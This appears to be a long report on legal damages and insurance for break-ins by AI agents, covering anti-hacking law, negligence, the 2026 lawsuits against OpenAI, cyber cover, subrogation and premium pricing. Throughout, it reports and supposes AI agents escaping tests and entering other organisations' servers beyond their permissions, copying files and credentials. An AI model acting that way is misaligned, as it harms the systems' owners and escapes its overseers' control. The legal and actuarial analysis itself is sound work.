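When punitive damages are limited to nine times compensation, each extra dollar of loss that a victim proves can raise the most it could collect by ten dollars. If the example firm proves $1.4 million in losses, the maximum award is $14 million, including $12.6 million in punitive damages. If it forgets to claim $100,000 of staff time, that maximum drops by $1 million.

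The firm can't count on getting close to $14 million, however. Under California law, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and if the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have been involved. Unless its managers ignored clear warnings, a developer whose agent escaped from a test is a much less obvious candidate for punishment than NSO, which built its product to get into other people's phones. Whether punitive damages could still help deter careless testing is a separate policy question.

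Later in the case, in October 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt for allegedly violating the injunction, because WhatsApp hadn't supplied enough proof. The judge wrote that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence, as quoted in Smalley (2026), *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Security teams dislike describing their systems in public, but a victim that keeps the details of its clean-up secret may have trouble recovering the cost.

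### Negligence and purely financial loss

Independent Tribune reports that lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents would most likely depend on negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone at the developer intended the break-in or knew about it.

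After so many disclosures, a developer would find it harder than in early July to argue that nobody could foresee such a break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's analysis, makes this point about the next organisation in OpenAI's position. The California Attorney General argues that even the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

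The economic loss rule is the more serious problem. In most American states, someone who carelessly causes purely financial harm to a stranger usually doesn't have to pay for it. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge gas leak had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The court rejected their claims because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. Judges worry that financial harm has no natural limit, since a single closed road can cost hundreds of shops a day's trade.

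That worry is weaker for a company whose own servers an agent entered than for that company's customers. The example firm could argue that the agent damaged its property by altering servers that the firm then had to rebuild. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property, and the argument is weaker for a copied file than for a deleted one. The firm could also argue that it had a special relationship with the developer, an exception that California allows. But that exception developed from dealings such as building work, where the defendant knew whose business it was affecting, so it doesn't fit well when an agent came across the company by chance.

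If the rule bars the firm's negligence claim, the firm recovers nothing on that claim. Otherwise, it can in principle recover the whole $1.76 million, including lost profit. The developer can ask for a reduction based on the firm's own mistakes. If a jury finds the firm 20% to blame for leaving a password exposed, the award falls to about $1.41 million.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone else's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the company complained about the hours it spent trying to block them. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A company that has to rebuild its servers because of an agent has a stronger claim under this test than Intel did, but a company whose files were only read may not.

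The victim may be able to sue more than one company, whichever claim it chooses. Meta says its model gained internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside tester. The victim could sue both companies and leave them to argue over how much each pays.

### When a contract limits the award

If the victim has a contract with the defendant, its terms may affect the award more than anything above. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta put its lost revenue at $380 million and its extra costs at $170 million, for a loss of about $500 million after subtracting $50 million of fuel it hadn't needed. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. If the limit were $9 million, Delta would recover less than 2% of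 its loss.

Delta sued for gross negligence and computer trespass as well as breach of contract, because liability caps often don't cover gross negligence or deliberate wrongs. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let the gross negligence and trespass claims proceed.

Most of the known victims of agent intrusions seem to have had no contract with the developer, but many companies now buy AI services, so a victim could easily be a customer. Suppose the example firm pays the developer $60,000 a year under terms that cap liability at twelve months' fees. If the cap applies, it reduces a $1.4 million award to $60,000. The firm would argue that the break-in had nothing to do with the service it bought, and whether that argument succeeded would depend on how broadly the clause was written. In California, the firm would have a second argument if the break-in was wilful, because the state's Supreme Court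 held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A cap is therefore more likely to limit damages for negligence than damages under section 502.

A victim can also recover damages for breach of contract. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn over the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. A contract claim works against an AI developer only if the developer accepted the victim's terms. An agent may arguably accept them on the developer's behalf by signing up for an account, but not by breaking in through a server.

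### The position in the United Kingdom

British law gives the victim fewer ways to claim damages. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya says it may not cover a company that has been only negligent or reckless. The act is also a criminal law that doesn't give victims their own right to damages. The victim would therefore mainly have to sue for negligence, and English courts are at least as strict as American ones about compensating purely financial loss. They also rarely award punitive damages.

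Under English law, a victim that has established liability can recover damages for staff time spent on the incident. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), where a burst water main had flooded a publisher's archive, the Court of Appeal held that a business must prove that the incident diverted its staff and significantly disrupted its work. A court can then normally infer that the staff would otherwise have earned the business at least what they cost. The example firm's ledger is based on the same assumption.

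### The lawsuits of 2026

Two of the lawsuits that followed the break-in at Hugging Face are directly about it, and neither will win damages for the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging wilful blindness. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

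LASST asks for an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, plus lawyers' fees, but no damages. The law it chose partly explains why. LASST alleges a violation of section 502, but it doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under that law, only an injunction or the return of money or property the defendant took from them.

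To sue, LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public on the incident. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can rely on diverted staff time. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

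California's own case, filed on 16 November, relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The state wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance and order OpenAI to restore or give up money it gained. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation:

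| One violation is | Number alleged | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| A loss of control during testing | more than 80 | more than $200,000 |
| An agent that took part in the attack | about 700 | $1.75 million |
| An edit to DseWiki, a site that agents allegedly altered in May and June | about 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| An action recorded in the attack | about 17,600 | $44 million |

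These totals illustrate the arithmetic and aren't predictions. California's courts have no single rule for counting violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopaedia salespeople who misled customers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation per customer, not one per lie. By analogy, a judge might count the organisations that agents entered, which would produce a very small penalty. Counting actions seems the least likely approach, since the number of actions is a poor measure of the harm. But large counts do happen. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The $2,500 rate is a maximum, and a judge can set less, as happened in that case.

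None of the penalty money would go to Hugging Face. The state's request for restoration probably won't help it much either, because OpenAI took files and credentials from Hugging Face but no money. The case could still help a victim indirectly, because a trial might force OpenAI to disclose the records that a private plaintiff needs to prove what the company knew. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages.

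OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep talking to the Attorney General's office. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when EconoTimes reported on them on 17 November, and there appears to have been no ruling in LASST's case either.

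### Why Hugging Face hasn't sued

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but Delangue has said it lacked the legal resources to sue. It also wanted OpenAI's records and computing power, which it was more likely to get by asking. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face didn't act, but the quoted remarks don't explain them. One possible reason is that Hugging Face hosts AI developers' models and so depends on good relations with them.

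Hugging Face's pending sale to Nvidia may now be another reason not to sue. A lawsuit would be a nuisance during an acquisition, and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. The likely award also looks small compared with the cost of winning it. If Hugging Face can prove a loss of only a few million dollars, that is a tiny fraction of the $12.93 billion Nvidia has agreed to pay.

Hugging Face still has time to sue, though. It discovered the break-in in July 2026, so it has until about July 2028 under the CFAA and July 2029 under section 502. The sale to Nvidia should be complete well before either deadline, and Hugging Face could then afford any lawyer it wanted. An insurer that has paid for part of the clean-up may have its own interest in suing.

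### The example firm's ledger in court

The marks below assume that the firm has proved a violation of the CFAA or section 502 and that no contract limits the award.

| Ledger line | Amount | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $600,000 | Recoverable | Courts have counted salaried hours, but the firm needs timesheets |
| Outside forensics | $500,000 | Recoverable | Both laws cover the cost of finding out what the agent did |
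| Rebuilding | $300,000 | Recoverable | Restores the earlier condition, if each rebuild had a reason |
| Legal work and notices | $200,000 | Disputed | Notices may not be a technological harm, and preparing a lawsuit isn't a response cost |
| Lost profit | about $164,000 | Disputed | Depends on the outage and on how many sales came back later |
| Hardening | $400,000 | Lost | Betterment |

About $1.4 million is recoverable, $364,000 is disputed and $400,000 cannot be recovered. These totals exclude the firm's possible $400,000 liability to its users and the $80,000 expected loss on copied code. The firm would have to claim the code loss under trade secret law, because the anti-hacking laws cover harm to systems, not the value of a secret.

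Suppose the firm has a 40% chance of proving that the developer acted intentionally or knowingly. Its expected award is then between $560,000 and about $706,000, depending on the disputed lines. If going to trial costs $1 million and the court doesn't make the developer pay the firm's lawyers, the firm loses money on average by suing. It would do better to settle for anything above what it expects to gain in court, or to claim on its own insurance.

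## Which insurance policy pays

Suppose a market research company sells price comparisons and uses an AI agent, built on a developer's model, to collect the prices. One price isn't on the public web, so the agent breaks into the example firm's servers to look for it. The firm loses about $1.76 million. The firm (the victim), the market research company (the deployer) and the developer each hold insurance policies that might pay.

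The victim's own cyber policy will usually pay first, because nobody has to prove fault. A deployer's or developer's policy pays for the victim's loss only if the victim or its insurer makes a claim against that company.

### Four kinds of policy

The table gives common American terms. Wording varies materially between policies, as the law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, so a company has to read its own policy.

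| Policy | Trigger | Common exclusions | Where an agent fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, such as unauthorised access or a network outage | Betterment, some state-backed attacks | An agent using a login that someone gave it |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A claim that the policyholder's technology product or service failed | Deliberate wrongdoing, problems the policyholder already knew about | An internal test, which isn't a service to anyone |
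| General liability | A claim for bodily injury, property damage or certain other injuries, such as defamation | Electronic data, sometimes generative AI | A break-in that harms only data |
| Crime | Theft or fraudulent transfer of money or property | Indirect losses, stolen information | An agent that takes no money and isn't trying to deceive anyone |

Cyber policies usually combine first-party and third-party cover. E&O and general liability are third-party cover, and crime cover is mainly first-party.

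The example firm's crime policy pays nothing because the agent took no money. If the agent had sent a payment from the firm's account, the firm and its insurer would probably argue about whether that was fraud. A similar question came up after criminals used deepfake video calls to get about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the parties to such a claim would likely dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

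### The victim's cyber policy

An agent that breaks in from outside looks much like an ordinary hacker to a cyber insurer, because the access is unauthorised and the victim needs the same forensics, rebuilding and legal advice. Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in a Reuters report published by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. She said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses stay within the cyber policy.

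Some policies require a malicious act, which could still be a problem for a claim because an agent trying to finish its task may not have committed one. *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Delangue said there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Under such a policy, an insurer could use that statement to dispute a claim. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have said whether it had cyber insurance.

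Suppose the example firm has the policy from the first comparison of prices. The policy pays costs above the first $100,000, up to a limit of $2 million, and excludes profit lost in the first 12 hours of an outage. It covers overtime and temporary staff but not ordinary salaries.

| Ledger line | Firm's loss | Amount the insurer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Outside forensics | $500,000 | $500,000 |
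| Rebuilding | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal work and notices | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lost profit | about $164,000 | about $144,000 |
| **Total** | **about $1.76 million** | **about $1.29 million** |

The insurer subtracts the first $100,000 and pays about $1.19 million. The firm bears the other $570,000, most of it salaries, and also pays $400,000 for its own hardening.

The firm could lose more of the payment by breaking the policy's rules on hiring and reporting. Many cyber policies require the insurer's consent before the policyholder hires outside specialists, or limit the choice to an approved list. If the firm hires a forensics company without following these rules, the insurer may not pay the whole $500,000 bill. Many policies also cover only incidents that the policyholder discovers and reports while the policy is in force. A victim that first hears of a break-in from a developer,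 as happened to two of the organisations Anthropic's agents entered, should tell its current insurer immediately.

### An agent with a valid login

Now suppose the example firm is a client of the market research company and gives the agent a login to the company's sales database. The agent finds a weakness, uses it to get into the customer records and exposes them. The repair bill might be the same, but the agent didn't break in at the start.

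Morgan Lewis and Carrier Management discuss almost the same case, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses and the agent exploits one. Whether a cyber policy pays could depend on a few words:

- If the trigger is "unauthorised access or use", the firm has a good argument, because the agent used its login to reach records that were off limits.
- If the trigger is an attack by an outsider, the insurer can reply that the firm invited the agent in.
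- If the trigger is the exposure of personal data, however it happened, the login may not matter at all.

The second wording has an odd result, since many cyber policies pay when an employee misuses a login. Garlick reports that Ed Ventham, a broker at Assured Cyber, advises companies to govern their agents "like a privileged employee". A policyholder could ask its insurer to make the same comparison and cover agents on the terms it already offers for rogue staff.

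Cyber cover is least likely to apply when the agent stays within its permissions and makes an expensive mistake. If the firm authorised the agent to delete old files and it deleted too many, there was no intrusion. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, a company that supplies insurers with data and standard policy forms, told Reuters that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. An errors and omissions (E&O) policy might cover such a loss if the agent belonged to a supplier.

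To show which case applies, the victim needs a record of what the agent had permission to do. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, along with any human approvals.

### What other insurers have said

QBE isn't the only insurer that wants to keep agents within ordinary cyber cover. A spokesperson for Beazley, a British insurer, told Reuters that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that Beazley is developing new cover. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA was more guarded, saying insurers "will need to continually review policy language" as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself. According to the report in Carrier Management, insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters see the importance of continuing to offer a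 product that responds to such events.

These statements are encouraging for a victim of an outside break-in and fit the wording of most cyber policies. But a remark to a journalist doesn't bind an insurer, and none of the three companies has described paying a claim for an agent intrusion.

Insurers may become stricter at renewal. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that they will probably cover AI with human oversight but have more difficulty with fully autonomous agents. That distinction makes sense for a deployer, which decides how closely to supervise its agents, but it would be unfair to a victim, which has no control over a stranger's agent.

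Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), put the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects roughly $28 billion by 2030, according to Carrier Management. Insurers also worry about accumulation, because one widely used model could cause losses at many policyholders at once. Soubra said that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for such events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding accumulation risks that nobody can currently insure, such as failures of "upstream AI model providers".

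An exclusion like that could unintentionally block the example firm's claim. Suppose the firm uses the same developer's model to answer customers' questions. An insurer might then argue that the developer is an upstream provider and that the break-in was one of its failures, even though the break-in had nothing to do with the service the firm bought. If the firm can't get the exclusion removed, it should ask for wording that limits the exclusion to failures of that service.

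### The deployer's policies

The example firm can demand its $1.76 million from the market research company. The third-party part of that company's cyber policy may pay, because it often covers claims that the policyholder's systems attacked someone else's. The company's E&O policy may also pay, since the agent was collecting prices for clients.

If different insurers sold the two policies, each may say that the other should pay. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes that policies state in advance how to divide a loss with mixed causes. Rosanes expects disputes in which the deployer blames the developer's model and the developer replies that the deployer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

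The deployer's general liability policy probably won't cover much of the loss. The standard American form doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so corrupted files aren't property damage. The firm could argue that it lost the use of its physical servers for four days, which can count as property damage, but the insurer would cite the exclusion for data losses.

Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add one of three optional exclusions for generative AI. They come from ISO, the part of Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers:

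| Form | What it excludes when generative AI causes the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include a model that writes code, so an agent that runs its own commands would probably count as generative AI. But the victim of an agent intrusion could seldom have used most of the cover they remove. The forms matter more when a chatbot defames someone or a robot injures a worker.

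The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, for claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Berkley introduced it for E&O policies, for directors and officers (D&O) policies, which cover managers who are sued personally, and for policies covering the managers of benefit plans. If the market research company's E&O policy had this exclusion, the policy would not cover the firm's claim. A developer with the same exclusion would have almost no E&O cover, since its whole business is developing AI.

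Afroze adds that AIG and Great American soon followed Berkley. This may overstate AIG's position, since the company told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had filed exclusions with regulators but had no plans to use them at the time. Still, Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis showing that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it entirely.

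An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and EconoFact points out that AI's part in a loss can be hard to prove. It may be easier to prove in agent intrusions, because the developer sometimes announces that its agent carried out the intrusion.

### Policies written for AI

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk. Rosanes reports that Trout and colleagues' study estimates more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the study, sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if companies stopped relying on silent cover. But insurers such as QBE also contributed, and the disputes over valid logins are a good reason to want clearer wording.

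Several companies now sell cover that names AI explicitly. Carrier Management lists Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL as offering protection against poor model performance, false outputs and infringement of intellectual property. Only some of their products come close to covering an agent intrusion:

- **Munich Re's aiSure** pays when a model performs worse than the seller promised. An agent that breaks into the wrong company may have performed its task very well, so this trigger fits badly.
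- **AXA XL's generative AI endorsement**, an addition to its cyber policies, is for companies that build their own models. It covers such things as poisoned training data, use of material without the rights to it, and breaches of AI regulation. The underlying cyber policy is more relevant to a break-in.
- **Armilla's liability policy** covers claims that an AI system failed to work as intended, with advertised limits of up to $25 million. The market research company could argue that an agent which breaks into servers to find a price has failed in this sense.
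- **AIUC** certifies agents against its own standard and insures them, with advertised limits of up to $50 million. It is the closest match because it insures harmful actions by agents, but its product is for agents in commercial use, and most of the known intrusions happened in tests.

A $25 million limit is about 14 times the example firm's loss. The deployer should worry more about whether "failure" includes an agent that does its job by illegal means, and should get the answer in writing before buying the policy.

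### Subrogation

The example firm's insurer has paid $1.19 million for harm that another company's agent caused. Subrogation lets it try to recover that money:

1. The insurer pays the firm's covered loss.
2. The insurer takes over the firm's legal claims against the deployer and the developer, up to the amount it has paid.
3. It sends both companies a demand and asks them to preserve the agent's logs.
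4. It negotiates a settlement or sues. In most American courts, the defendants can't reduce what they owe by pointing out that the firm was insured.
5. It divides any recovery with the firm, which is still short by $570,000.

The last step can cause disputes. Suppose the developer settles for $700,000. Many American states follow a "made whole" rule, under which the policyholder recovers its full loss before the insurer gets anything, unless the policy provides otherwise. Under that rule, the firm would receive $570,000 and the insurer $130,000. Dividing the money in proportion to their losses would give the insurer about $474,000 and the firm about $226,000. English law is less generous to the policyholder, which recovers its share of the first slice of loss (here, $100,000) only after the insurer has recovered its payment.

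Cyber insurers use this right. In 2025 ACE American sued two technology suppliers, Congruity 360 and Trustwave, to recover $500,000 it had paid a staffing company after a ransomware attack. The suppliers were responsible for some of the staffing company's systems or security. The victim of an agent intrusion often has no such relationship with the agent's developer, so the victim's insurer has a harder case.

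An insurer seeking recovery has only the rights its policyholder had, so it faces every legal obstacle the example firm faced. It has to prove intent or knowledge under the anti-hacking laws, or overcome the economic loss rule in negligence. If the firm was the developer's customer and a $60,000 liability cap applies, the insurer can recover no more than that. It also gets no extra time to sue.

A victim can sign away the claim against the developer. Some commercial contracts include a waiver of subrogation, in which a customer agrees in advance that its insurer won't pursue the supplier. A victim can also release the developer from liability after the break-in, perhaps in exchange for logs or computing power. If Hugging Face had an insurer and agreed to such a deal without the insurer's consent, the insurer might refuse to pay or demand its money back.

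An insurer also generally can't sue its own policyholder over the risk it agreed to insure. Even where separate policies make a claim possible, an insurer that covers both the victim and the developer has little to gain from bringing a claim that it would also have to pay. In a small market with a few large insurers, the same insurer could cover both fairly often.

The biggest obstacle to subrogation may be the cost of a trial. With a 40% chance of winning, a $1.19 million claim is worth about $480,000, less than half the cost of a $1 million trial. But an insurer, unlike a single victim, can combine claims. If one developer's agents broke into ten of an insurer's policyholders, the insurer could pursue ten claims of that size together, for a total of $11.9 million. At the same odds, they would be worth about $4.8 million, enough to justify even a $2 million trial. Insurers are therefore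 most likely to pursue the developer when many of their policyholders suffer similar break-ins.

### The developer's policies

If the example firm or its insurer claims against the developer, the developer can turn to its own policies. Its E&O cover fits a failure in a product that customers use, as in the market research case, but fits an escaped test badly because the developer wasn't providing a service to anyone. The third-party part of its cyber policy may fit better, for the same reason as the deployer's.

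A victim might find it easier to collect on an outside tester's errors and omissions (E&O) policy. In most of the known cases, Irregular built the tests as a service to developers. Irregular presumably has much less money than the developers do, so its insurance matters more to a victim.

A victim who sues under the anti-hacking laws must prove intent, but liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. In California, section 533 of the Insurance Code also prevents insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts, and state law doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages. Stronger evidence that managers knew where their agents were going therefore makes the developer's insurer less likely to pay. Negligence is much easier to insure, but it is the claim that the economic loss rule is most likely to bar.

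Timing could also be a problem for the developer. E&O policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, and they exclude problems that the policyholder knew about but didn't disclose when it bought the policy. If a developer sees its agents reach the internet in May and renews its policy in June without disclosing this, the new policy might not cover the resulting claims.

### How much cover developers have

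People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. Another source said the figure was much lower, according to a reprint of the newspaper's report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, so the $300 million is best treated as an upper estimate.

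That would be enough to pay for about 170 intrusions like the one at the example firm. But the developer might need the same money for copyright claims or lawsuits over deaths, and legal fees often count towards a liability limit. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that the insurance sector didn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. Kalinich said insurers can't afford a single mistake that causes losses across many companies at once.

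The Decoder adds that OpenAI was considering self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for claims. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

In the investor prospectus for its planned stock market debut, which Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also left open whether the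 law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. Insurers need the answer too, because product liability and E&O are often separate policies.

The public version, a registration statement filed with American regulators on 26 October, was more explicit about insurance. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

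Companies going public list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly because shareholders may sue over anything left out. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence that Anthropic hasn't found enough insurance for one, which agrees with what Kalinich said about the market.

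Sellers reports that the filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. A deployer with such an indemnity might be able to pass the example firm's whole claim to the developer, but only if the indemnity covers losses from a break-in. One limited to copyright claims would not.

A large developer's insurance hardly affects whether the victim of an ordinary intrusion gets paid. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and could easily pay $1.76 million. Insurance matters more when the defendant is a small deployer or an outside tester, or when the loss exceeds what even a large developer could pay.

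## Setting a premium for agent intrusions

To set a premium for the example firm, an insurer would normally multiply the expected number of incidents by the average cost of each, keep the part that the policy would pay, and add a margin for expenses and capital. But insurers have seen almost no claims from agent intrusions, so they have little data for estimating the number of incidents or their average cost.

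### Frequency and severity

Actuaries call the number of incidents in a year the frequency and the cost of an incident the severity. If a firm has N incidents in a year, costing X₁, X₂ and so on, its total loss is:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

*A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) states the usual assumptions formally. However many incidents there are, their costs are independent of each other and come from the same distribution, and that distribution has a finite average. If the number of incidents doesn't affect their size, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of incidents times the average cost:

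E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The insurer bears only part of this. The policyholder pays the first slice of each loss, the deductible D, and the insurer pays the rest up to the limit L. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, write the insurer's payment on a loss of x like this:

| Size of the loss | Insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Below D | Nothing |
| Between D and D + L | x − D |
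| Above D + L | L |

The insurer works out the average payment over all possible losses and multiplies it by the expected number of incidents. It then divides by its target loss ratio, the share of premiums it plans to pay out in claims:

Premium = E[N] × E[payment] ÷ loss ratio

With a loss ratio of 65%, the insurer keeps 35 cents of each premium dollar for staff, brokers' commissions and a return on the capital it holds for bad years. Actual loss ratios vary a lot between insurers. Trout and colleagues report that in 2020, the average loss ratios of the best 25% and worst 25% of large American cyber insurers were 74 percentage points apart.

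### A premium for the example firm

Suppose the example firm has a 2% chance of an agent intrusion each year, though nobody knows the real figure. Suppose also that the cost of an intrusion follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Actuaries often use this distribution for losses that are mostly modest but occasionally enormous. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) found this pattern in past cyber losses and fitted the lognormal and three other skewed curves to the losses from each type of incident.

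A lognormal distribution needs a median, here $500,000, and a measure of spread called sigma, here 2. With this spread, about two thirds of intrusions cost between $68,000 and $3.7 million. The mean is:

$500,000 × e^(2² ÷ 2) ≈ $3.7 million

About five intrusions in six cost less than the mean. At a 2% yearly chance, the expected loss is about $74,000 a year.

Now suppose the policy has no deductible and a limit of $5 million. For a lognormal loss with median m, the average payment per intrusion is:

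E[payment] = mean × Φ((ln(L/m) − σ²) ÷ σ) + L × (1 − Φ(ln(L/m) ÷ σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term covers losses below the limit, and the second covers the 12.5% of intrusions that exceed it, for which the insurer pays the full $5 million. The terms add up to about $1.36 million. Multiplying that by 2% gives about $27,000 a year, and dividing by 0.65 gives a premium of about $42,000.

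| Limit | Insurer's expected payments per year | Premium | Share of expected loss above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $11,000 | $17,000 | 85% |
| $5 million | $27,000 | $42,000 | 63% |
| $10 million | $36,000 | $56,000 | 51% |
| $50 million | $56,000 | $87,000 | 24% |

With the $5 million limit, 63% of the expected loss, or about $47,000 a year, stays uninsured. The firm bears it unless it can recover the money from whoever caused the intrusion. A company with $100 million in revenue couldn't pay the largest of these losses, so its customers and creditors would bear some of them.

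The limit also protects the insurer from its own ignorance. Sigma is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on rare, very large losses, but the premium doesn't change much with it:

| Sigma | Mean loss | Expected loss per year | Premium with a $5 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.5 million | $31,000 | $34,000 |
| 2 | $3.7 million | $74,000 | $42,000 |
| 2.5 | $11.4 million | $228,000 | $47,000 |

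The expected loss rises more than sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the premium rises by only 40%. An insurer can therefore sell this policy without knowing much about catastrophes, and a modest premium is poor evidence that the whole risk is small.

The median matters much more to the insurer. A mean of $3.7 million is about ten times the $374,000 that NetDiligence found for insurance claims from companies of the firm's size. If sigma stays at 2 but the median falls to about $51,000, the mean matches those claims and the premium drops to about $8,800. The $42,000 premium therefore suits an insurer who expects agent intrusions to cost far more than ordinary break-ins. The known cases give little support for that so far, though they are too few to rule it out.

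### Pricing without claims

An estimate of frequency gets better as claims accumulate. As a rule of thumb, its relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of claims, so 100 claims give an error of about 10%. Ordinary cyber insurers have plenty of claims to work from. Help Net Security describes a 2026 report by the insurer At-Bay based on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for one year). If 2% of those policy years had produced a claim, there would be more than 2,000 claims and the error would be about 2%. Nobody knows how many companies have been exposed to agent intrusions, but even if that number were known, the eight known cases would give an error of about 35%.

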